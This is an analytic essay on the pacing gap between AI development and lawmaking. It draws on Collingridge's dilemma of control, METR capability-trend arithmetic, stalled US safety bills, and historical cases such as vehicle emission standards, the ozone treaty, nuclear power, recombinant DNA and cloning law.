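# The pace gap between technology and policy: can AI be governed without predicting breakthroughs?

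## Why law arrives after the technology it governs

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and oversight that govern it. The book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) examined the problem when people were worried about nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and the brain sciences. Artificial intelligence has since become the hardest case, because a major statute takes years and AI companies now release stronger systems every few months. One common conclusion is that governments can't shape AI unless they learn to predict it. Another is that they can do useful work while lagging behind the technology, without knowing what the next advance will be. The choice between these views depends on what the lag consists of, because parts of it have nothing to do with prediction.

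In the chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology is accelerating while legal institutions have become slower. Marchant pointed to steady exponential growth in computing power and similar gains in DNA sequencing and brain scanning. Meanwhile, legislatures gridlock, agencies' rules become hard to change, and courts move slowly. As a result, some activities are governed by obsolete rules, and others have no meaningful oversight.

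American smog law is the book's example of obsolescence. Congress tied the duty to reach clean air to one ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it, although the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Enforcing the old duty after an update would have been absurd, and anyone who had thought seriously about the statute could have foreseen the problem. AI supplies an example of missing oversight, where not even an outdated rule binds anyone. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm recounted in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, did not cover general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT.

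Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, considered the possibility that the gap is inevitable and that law should take notice of a technology only when it nears the market. His reasons for starting earlier were mostly practical. Officials who follow a technology from early on have less to learn at the end, and they can influence its design while it is still open. Changing a technology becomes difficult or impossible once it is entrenched, meaning that other systems, investments, habits and interests have grown up around it. Entrenchment is half of what David Collingridge called the dilemma of control: a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change afterwards. Askland's argument supports early attention to a technology, but it doesn't establish that officials need to predict its development.

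### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers are interested in it because a company can count it and can largely plan it before the model exists. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do by setting it tasks, often with tools and a time limit, and scoring the results. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits of human values. Because alignment is separate from capability, a model may be able to write malicious software but reliably decline to do so. A rule about what models can do would not distinguish that model from one that complies.

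### From harm to enforcement

Getting from a harm to a remedy takes six steps: the harm appears, somebody recognises it, somebody drafts a bill, the legislature passes it, an agency implements it, and officials and courts enforce it.

A harm may be slow to appear because a technology's effects depend on uses that nobody has thought of yet, and legislatures can do nothing to shorten that delay. In the foreword to Marchant and colleagues' book, the philosopher Peter French asked who could have foreseen in the 1960s, when the US government was funding military research on computer networks, that a quarter of humanity would come to use the Internet.

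Recognition depends on who holds the facts. Askland worried that knowledge of a technology's costs and benefits might stay within a small circle of researchers, and AI companies do hold much of the knowledge about AI. Outsiders can test what the companies release, but testing takes time too. METR, a nonprofit that runs capability evaluations, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that evaluating a model takes at least one to two weeks of work. This includes roughly a thousand runs, checks for cheating by the model, and frequent restarts when the equipment breaks. In May 2026 the same page listed three recent models from leading companies for which METR had no result.

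Drafting a law is slow because its wording has to keep applying as practices change. Askland gives the example of privacy, where legislators write a rule around how companies handle data that year, the companies change their practice, and the rule no longer covers them. Passing a law is slow for more familiar reasons. A bill competes with other legislative business for hearings and floor time, and its opponents only have to block it once.

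Then an agency has to turn the statute into working rules. In the United States it usually publishes a proposal, takes comments, and may have to defend the result in court, sometimes more than once. The agency can skip the comment period through direct final rulemaking, but a single adverse comment forces it to withdraw the rule, so this works only when nobody objects. Some bills also include a delay. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, most of whose measures would start only 18 months after it became law. A new regulator needs time like this to hire people and write standards, but AI models keep changing in the meantime.

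Enforcement needs people, and Long, in *AI v. the Law*, counts the limited capacity of enforcement bodies as part of the pacing problem. Long contrasts an old case of a phone spammer in Kansas with today's virtual spammers, who are often hard even to identify. When the facts change again, someone has to redraft the law. In 1982, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi was already worried about statutes that legislatures pass and then leave alone. He wanted judges to update them because he doubted that agencies, with their bias towards the status quo, would do it often enough. Askland doubts that most legal systems would accept judges having that power.

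Better foresight would speed up recognition of a problem and perhaps the drafting of a law. It would do very little for the rest of the process, because even a perfect forecast of next year's models wouldn't give legislatures more days in session or regulators more inspectors.

### Slowness, ignorance and incapacity

People conflate three problems when they say that law lags behind technology. These are slowness (rules come late), ignorance (nobody knows what to require) and incapacity (a government lacks the staff, legal powers or political will to act on what it knows). A legislature can have any one of these problems without the others. Faster procedure won't help legislators who don't know what to require, and more research won't give them a majority if they lack one.

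The US Congress in autumn 2026 is a fairly clear case of incapacity despite many proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the main safety bills. One, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have made large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they treat as dangerous and the safeguards each requires. Another would have had the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. A third would have required a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill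 on Wednesday*, found two more proposals in the Senate, one for another kill switch and one for a ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for a vote on either.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Nineteen days later the talks were at a standstill, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, had given up on any committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The one measure that still looked possible by then concerned the electricity costs of AI and was "relatively toothless", according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

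Politicians gave several reasons. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought that the warnings were overstated, that the companies could police themselves, and that a moratorium would hand China the lead. Senator Maria Cantwell opposed a weak federal standard that would override stronger state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan bill, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats for that reason. Senator John Barrasso cited limited time on the Senate floor. Only the dispute over whether the danger is real has much to do with facts about AI. The others concern federalism, rivalry with China and floor time, and no forecast would settle them.

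The public also wanted regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI. The best evidence that ignorance wasn't the obstacle comes from the states. Legislators in California and New York knew no more about the next model than senators did, yet both states passed laws requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

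The position had moved a little by early December, when Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The only one with a Republican sponsor was a discussion draft. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when a Congress ends, and this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Part of the inaction may also be deliberate rather than a sign of incapacity, since a Speaker who believes that companies should regulate themselves is choosing not to act.

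### Thirty-nine months, counted in doublings

Legislation can take years even when there is political will to pass it, and AI can change a lot in that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, for example, and it entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply later still.

One measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person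 would.

Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching some 110 minutes with OpenAI's model o3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon now doubles faster, about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR needed the new set because its existing tasks had not kept pace with the models. By May 2026 it was warning that those tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

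If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 11 times (39 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10.8) in the 39 months between the proposal of a law and its entry into force. It therefore grows roughly 2,000-fold (2¹¹ = 2,048) over that period.

That isn't what happened while Europe was writing the AI Act. The 3.6-month rate is recent. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The choice of rate matters enormously over 39 months:

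| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Doublings in 39 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Wijk and colleagues, from 2019 | 5.6 | about 50-fold |
| 135 days | ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 | 8.8 | about 450-fold |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 10.8 | about 1,800-fold |

So the AI Act's drafters faced a change closer to fifty-fold. The larger figure assumes that a law is proposed now, that it takes just as long, and that the trend holds throughout. The last assumption is unreliable because, starting from 27 hours, it implies tasks that would take a skilled person about 25 years of full-time work, and no one has a way to set or time such tasks.

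Small errors in the doubling time also compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the trend, but a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months could turn an 1,800-fold increase into anything from about 900-fold to about 4,200-fold. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

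The tasks are also narrow. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success that a program can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with the companies' own data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This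 gap casts more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR's measurements, but the 2,000-fold figure also involves extrapolation.

The time horizon doesn't measure harm. A model that handles tasks 2,000 times as long isn't 2,000 times as dangerous, because harm depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well aligned it is. Laws don't go out of date in proportion to the horizon either. A statute that lists particular systems may be useless after two or three doublings, whereas a duty to report serious accidents could still work after all eleven. The arithmetic supports the more modest conclusion that when a procedure takes three years, policymakers can't assume the technology will be similar at the end. During the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait alone, the horizon would double five times at the current rate, a 32-fold increase, and would grow about sixfold even at the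 old rate of one doubling every seven months.

### A gap that governments helped to make

Some scholars think it is misleading to describe law as chasing technology. Doezema and Frahm, writing in The New Atlantis, call this description the "law-lag narrative", a term from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff, and trace the idea to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century. They argue that governments helped create the AI that law is now said to lag behind. Since at least 2017, governments have published strategies to speed up the adoption of AI. Canada and France had national programmes, Britain offered tax breaks, and in May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes.

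Doezema and Frahm argue that the missing rules were partly a choice. In 2016 President Barack Obama said that regulation should stay minimal early in AI's development. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to large technology companies, and lobbying by such companies helped keep general-purpose AI out of the first draft of the AI Act. Doezema and Frahm object that talk of law catching up with technology hides both this history and the question of whether the public wants the technology at all.

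A related argument is that AI was never lawless. Trump made it bluntly in his September 2026 remark about existing powers, and the Commerce Department had already given it some support. In June, without a new statute or a 39-month wait, the department had used export controls, which govern what may leave the country, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

Ramzanali and Lenhart agree that Congress left gaps, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson about old law. They say Congress has built up "regulatory debt", a term based on the "technical debt" that programmers run up when they ship hasty code. A government runs up this debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. Congress never dealt with the problems of the markets that AI now builds on, such as data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and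 each added patch is more burdensome than the last. One of their examples of a patch is the June restriction, which informal negotiations ended within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard this sort of regulation by the president as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart are also skeptical of self-regulation. Several technology executives have praised the idea of an industry body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, but they argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and a federal agency.

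Much of the critique seems right, but explaining who created the gap between law and technology doesn't narrow it. Funding research lets a government influence where a technology goes, but officials still have to work out what to require of a particular model and find people who can inspect it. They can also apply old law very quickly, as they did in June, but the result then was a suspension followed by a negotiation, with no standing rule for the next developer to follow.

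The critics do change the explanation for the gap. If a legislature chose to leave a technology alone, calling the result "lag" makes a decision look inevitable and leads people to seek better forecasts when what they lack is votes. A legislature that chose the gap can also close it without predicting anything. But closing it gets harder the longer Congress waits, because businesses and users keep building around the existing rules, or the absence of rules.

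## The dilemma of control, and how earlier technologies were governed

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

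Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on oil. By 1980 the effects were obvious, but other industries and whole cities had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, rewrote the dilemma as a formal argument. Slightly simplified, it runs:

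1. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
2. If it is at an early stage, control is impossible.
3. If it is at a late stage, control is not feasible.
4. So control is either impossible or not feasible.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks societies can control technology has to reject a premise. Forecasters deny that early control is impossible, because they hope to predict the effects. Collingridge thought such prediction was hopeless and tried to make late control easier. Croy denies that every technology is at one stage or the other, since most spend years in between, when their effects are partly known and they are partly entrenched. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and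 "late" mean. They also doubt his picture of control as something politicians impose from outside, because researchers shape a technology while they develop it.

### How the dilemma differs from the pacing problem

Some critics of early regulation see the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem, with more attention to social causes and a built-in argument for controlling technologies while they are young. To test this, suppose that it takes k years after a technology appears for people to know enough to regulate it well, that making and applying a law takes another L years, and that change becomes too costly e years after the technology appears. The law takes effect in time only if k + L is less than e.

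The pacing problem is mostly about L. The dilemma, in its strictest form, is the claim that k is greater than e. If that is true, even a legislature that could act overnight would fail. Passing laws faster would not have helped a parliament foresee smog in 1908, for example. The dilemma can also arise without the pacing problem. Nuclear power, one of Collingridge's main examples, develops slowly, and legislators have years to respond while a plant is being built. It still becomes entrenched, because so much money is invested before anyone learns whether the decision was a good one.

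The dilemma of control is therefore distinct from the pacing problem, although the two interact. If people learn enough before the technology is entrenched (k is less than e), the speed of lawmaking determines whether they can use what they have learned. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on assessing AI policy, treats the pacing problem as a separate difficulty that compounds the dilemma. AI probably makes all three quantities worse. New models make some existing knowledge obsolete, which raises k, and rapid adoption lowers e. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar point, that when companies continuously deploy AI in critical infrastructure, people may recognise the harm only after a lot of it has happened.

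Collingridge thought that early decisions mattered, but his advice was about what kind of decision to make, and it applies to promoters of a technology as much as to regulators. The critics are therefore also wrong that his dilemma is inherently an argument for early control.

### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people can't prove their decisions right and should expect some to be wrong. Standard decision theory deals with risk, where the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Collingridge thought that people make choices about new technology under ignorance, where even the list is incomplete, so they can't work out which option has the best expected result. He advised them to prefer correctable decisions. His word was "corrigible", which AI researchers now use for systems that accept correction.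 A decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply.

One way to achieve this is to keep options open by developing several technologies at once. Another is to choose systems whose performance is insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice makes little difference to the result. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy the control cost. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice turns out badly.

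Managing entrenchment means continuing to question a technology after people have adopted it, and not giving it extra protection. Genus and Stirling take Collingridge's views to imply that governments shouldn't prop up favoured technologies with subsidies or tax breaks. The national AI strategies of the late 2010s did roughly the opposite. Collingridge also described a trap in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers use more energy because it is plentiful, and the higher demand seems to prove the planners right. Smaller or more varied systems then look riskier than they are.

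Very large units can be cheaper to run when the decision to build them is right, but a wrong decision is slow and expensive to reverse because they combine long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and prefabricated tower blocks. Frontier AI also relies on large, specialised data centres, but a company can withdraw a model from its own servers almost at once, and Anthropic's suspension of June 2026 lasted only weeks.

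Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that deciding how much to buy requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Suppose a country can build one large power plant for $10 billion or several small ones for $12 billion. If the choice turns out to be a mistake, the country loses the whole $10 billion on the large plant, but it can stop building the small ones after spending $4 billion. If p is the probability of a mistake, the small plants cost an average of (12 − 8p) billion dollars, which is less than the large plant's $10 billion only if p is above 25%. In 1908, nobody could have estimated any of the equivalent numbers for the car. Nobody could even have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because the means to do it didn't exist.

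Croy also rejects the advice to keep as many options open as possible. Every decision closes some options and opens others. The important thing is to keep the useful ones, which again takes some foresight. A less flexible approach may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer any option, so one might as well choose at random. With a little knowledge, it is sensible to develop varied options and make sure that some of them are correctable.

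In the power plant example, though, the planner doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is likely to be above a quarter. Past projects of the same kind can help with that even when nobody can forecast the new one. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as saying that the knowledge that helps people avoid big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions. Croy is right that correctability requires some prediction, but the prediction can be crude.

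Genus and Stirling's larger complaint is that people often cite the dilemma but mostly ignore Collingridge's remedies. They value his proposal to judge a technology by qualities that people can examine now, such as openness, diversity, flexibility and reversibility, instead of by forecasts of its effects. He also wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, even a veto, but Genus and Stirling argue that he didn't explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful companies and ministries. They also argue that his preference for small steps fits badly with problems that seem to need large and urgent ones, such as climate change.

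### Six kinds of risk

In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the environmental lawyer Edward Parson tested the dilemma against what had happened since Collingridge wrote. Read strictly, the dilemma implies that societies can't manage technological risk at all, and Parson thinks history clearly refutes that. He assessed knowledge and control separately. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are, which activities affect them and how harm occurs. Control combines technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Both vary between technologies and over time, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

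Parson found three kinds of risk that societies had managed fairly well and three that had been harder to manage. He presents these categories as illustrations, and they overlap.

| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Parson's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Contested at first, then stronger | Emissions from combustion, industrial waste |
| System with precaution built in | Poor for rare disasters | Strong | Nuclear power, aviation, power grids |
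| Risky scientific research | Very poor | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, modified flu viruses, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Poor and disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, ozone depletion, acid rain |
| Risk driven by social reaction | Poor until people use the technology | Weak, because it has to reach many users | Smartphones, climate engineering |
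| Loosely defined technology | Poor, because the risks are so varied | Weak, because rules miss their target | AI, cloning, nanotechnology |

Most of the successes in governing technology involved harms that arose through familiar mechanisms. A new engine or factory process may be hard to understand, but it still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists already know a good deal about what those do. Regulation still lagged, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up, but it did catch up. Some AI risks are also familiar. Fraud is a known harm whether a person or a model writes the letter, and lawmakers can prohibit it without understanding the model.

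Smog and ozone depletion are more instructive cases for AI because both were hard to control at first. Governments acted on them even though scientists had discovered the harm only after the products causing it were in wide use.

### Car exhaust: a limit that no available device could meet

In the early 1950s, Arie Haagen-Smit found that car exhaust was causing the smog in Los Angeles. Kenneth Hahn, a county official, wanted to require control devices on cars sold there. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reports that the county's lawyers advised that any such rule would be void until somebody had perfected a satisfactory device and brought it to market. Carmakers therefore had little reason to produce one. A later lawsuit accused them of colluding to keep clean technology off the market, and MIT OpenCourseWare's timeline of air-quality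 policy lists a settlement that barred them from exchanging unpublished policies on pollution devices.

The Clean Air Amendments (U.S. Congress, 1970) set limits on car emissions before the technology to meet them was ready. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the rules allowed for 1970 models. From the 1976 model year, their nitrogen oxide emissions had to be 90% below the average measured in 1971 models. Congress did not specify a technology. The bill's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, accepted that the limits might mean asking industry for "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

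The law also made provision in case Muskie was wrong. A manufacturer could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend a limit for one year, and the agency had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. It could grant the suspension only if doing so was essential to the public interest or public health, the companies had tried in good faith to meet the limit, the applicant had shown that no adequate technology was available in time, and an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated that such technology was available. If the agency granted the suspension, it had to set an interim limit at the strictest level that available technology could achieve. The agency also had to report to Congress on progress every year.

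These provisions produced much of the knowledge that Congress had lacked. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA assessed the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant suspensions. A company that wanted more time had to explain what it had tried. Under the earlier approach in Los Angeles, a carmaker benefited when there was no device and didn't have to explain anything.

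About 81% of 1975 models had catalytic converters that removed carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, up from none in 1974. By 1981, 69% had fuel injection, a more advanced three-way catalyst that also removed nitrogen oxides, or both. Lead residues made the converters less effective, so fuel suppliers had to change an entrenched product and provide unleaded petrol. Some of the innovation came from outside the car industry. Tao's case study describes how Johnson Matthey, a precious-metals company with no experience of the car market, developed a converter because the standards would create demand for it. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) used patents to study the standards from 1970 to 1998 and found that both carmakers and their suppliers had responded with more advanced technology.

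The companies missed the original dates. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that the full cut in hydrocarbons was delayed until 1980 and the limits on the other two pollutants until 1981. Congress also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which reduced the required cut from 90% to about 75%. Even five years late, a 75% cut was far more than the industry had offered when limits depended on a device being available first.

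This approach, which scholars call technology forcing, doesn't always work, even within the same industry. In 1970 safety regulators ordered carmakers to fit passive protection, in practice airbags, for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. The programme stopped and started and, according to experts cited by Lee and colleagues, missed its goals. One explanation is that carmakers took the EPA more seriously because it needed an act of Congress for long delays, while the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. Lee and colleagues suspect that differences between the technologies also mattered.

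As with cars in 1970, a few companies make AI, know most about it and will probably not make it safer at their own expense as quickly as the public would like. Regulators could set a required result and let the companies choose the technique, but they would have trouble measuring the result. An inspector can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile on a test bench, but no instrument gives a comparable reading for alignment. Congress also had more evidence that its standard was feasible than Muskie's remark suggests. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that developers have shown to be feasible at least in experiments or pilot projects. If researchers can't yet demonstrate an AI safeguard on a small scale, companies facing a deadline may only claim to have met it. And smog does its damage gradually, so the country could wait until 1981.

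### Ozone: a first limit that was too weak

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers had used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foams for decades because the chemicals seemed harmless. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and industry switched to other propellants and pump sprays, which Lee and colleagues describe as cheaper than the products they replaced.

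The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set international limits on CFCs. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, but they hadn't yet settled its cause. The evidence against CFCs became much stronger within months. Halving consumption was clearly not enough, so in London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, though developing countries had longer.

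The negotiators had made the first limit easy to correct. Under the treaty, expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. A two-thirds vote of the parties can then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another round of ratification. In the notation used earlier, the negotiators accepted a large L once to have a small one afterwards. The system also coped with mistakes about substitutes. Some substitutes damaged ozone too, though less, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added limits on the first group in 1992 and on the second in 2016, by the slower route of amending the treaty.

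So governments didn't have to foresee in 1987 what the right limit would be in 1996. But they had several advantages that AI regulators lack. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage every year, whereas the same amount of computing power trains a more capable model as methods improve. Manufacturers could replace CFCs because customers wanted cold food, and the damage to ozone was a side effect. With AI, the capability that customers pay for is often the dangerous one. A model that finds software flaws for programmers to fix can also find them for a thief. The ozone layer recovers slowly once emissions stop, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall the copies.

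A rule can also be easy to change without being correctable in Collingridge's sense. An easily revised rule protects the public only if evidence plays some part in the revision. In autumn 2025, the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, which had not yet fully come into force. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that political commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. The revision may improve the law, but it did not come from a scheduled expert review like those under the ozone treaty.

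### Nuclear power and aviation: more precaution than anyone could justify

Complex systems such as nuclear plants and airliners rarely fail, so engineers can't wait for a disaster before learning how to make them safer. These systems have several layers of protection, in the equipment, the operating procedures and the training, so that one failure doesn't become a catastrophe. Airlines and regulators also track minor failures closely, which lets them learn even when crashes are rare. Some of this precaution might turn out to be excessive if people understood the risks perfectly, but they don't, and Parson thinks the excess is reasonable.

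Parson's figures for deaths from nuclear accidents are surprisingly low. He puts deaths from public exposure to radiation at zero for Three Mile Island in 1979 and at roughly zero for Fukushima in 2011, although the evacuation around Fukushima killed about 50 ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and Parson uses a United Nations projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, though such estimates vary widely. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone, more than three times the Chernobyl estimate.

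This record fits poorly with Collingridge's use of nuclear power as a leading example of his dilemma, but it doesn't refute him. His main complaint was that mistaken investments in nuclear power would be expensive to reverse, which can be true even if the plants are safe. Parson's verdict also excludes long-term waste storage and the diversion of material to weapons, where he thinks precaution is still inadequate.

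A few companies train frontier models in a few large data centres, which inspectors could plausibly reach. Nuclear power is similarly concentrated in a few plants, but the similarity ends when AI models go into use. Aviation regulators deal with standardised aircraft that stay in service for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months and lose some operating experience each time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that oversight has to work across very large numbers of users and institutions, so manual checks may fail where automated ones, despite their faults, could work.

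Nuclear safety also had political support that AI safety lacks. People dreaded a meltdown, and almost nobody opposed strict control in principle. By contrast, politicians in Washington still dispute whether the danger from AI is real.

### Recombinant DNA, and the possibility of luck

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape and spread. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. They met the next year at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. Work then resumed under new laboratory safety rules, and no catastrophe followed.

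Parson groups this case with two later ones. In one, some experts feared that particle colliders on Long Island and near Geneva might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. In the other, some feared experiments that made lethal flu viruses easier to transmit between mammals. Knowledge of the risks was so poor that experts disagreed even about whether they deserved serious study, but control was unusually strong. Governments paid for most of the work and could withhold the money, as the United States was doing with the flu experiments when Parson wrote. There were few researchers, most of them knew one another, and they could pause their work without losing a market.

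Parson is cautious about calling these cases successes. The risk assessments may have been sound, or they may have been closer to a ritual before a gamble that happened to turn out well, and the outcomes can't show which. Two safe outcomes are consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a probability of disaster as high as 78% in each programme (since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05). Nobody believes the risk was nearly that high, but the reasons come almost entirely from physics and biology rather than from the safe outcomes. The colliders' safe record is also harder to interpret, because nobody would have survived to record a disaster. Parson has fewer doubts about the record of aviation and nuclear power, where operators have learned from many smaller failures.

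AI research used to resemble the biology of 1974 more closely than it does now. A few laboratories still do the most advanced work, and their researchers could in principle agree to stop. But investors pay for the work, the same model is often both the experiment and the product, and a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. Parson notes, though, that public decisions about risky research can influence private researchers too.

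### Cloning, AI and the trouble with names

Some technologies are difficult to regulate because their names cover so many different activities. Parson listed AI among them in 2016, along with cloning, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The public debates each one as if it were a single thing, and legislators draw boundaries that include harmless activities or leave out dangerous ones. His example is cloning bans, which researchers easily got around.

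Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by placing the nucleus of an adult cell in an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The prohibition didn't apply to this method, because an unfertilised egg isn't an embryo. The act also defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which the new method skipped, so in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the act didn't cover cloned embryos at all. The ruling left no clear statutory bar to cloning a human being.

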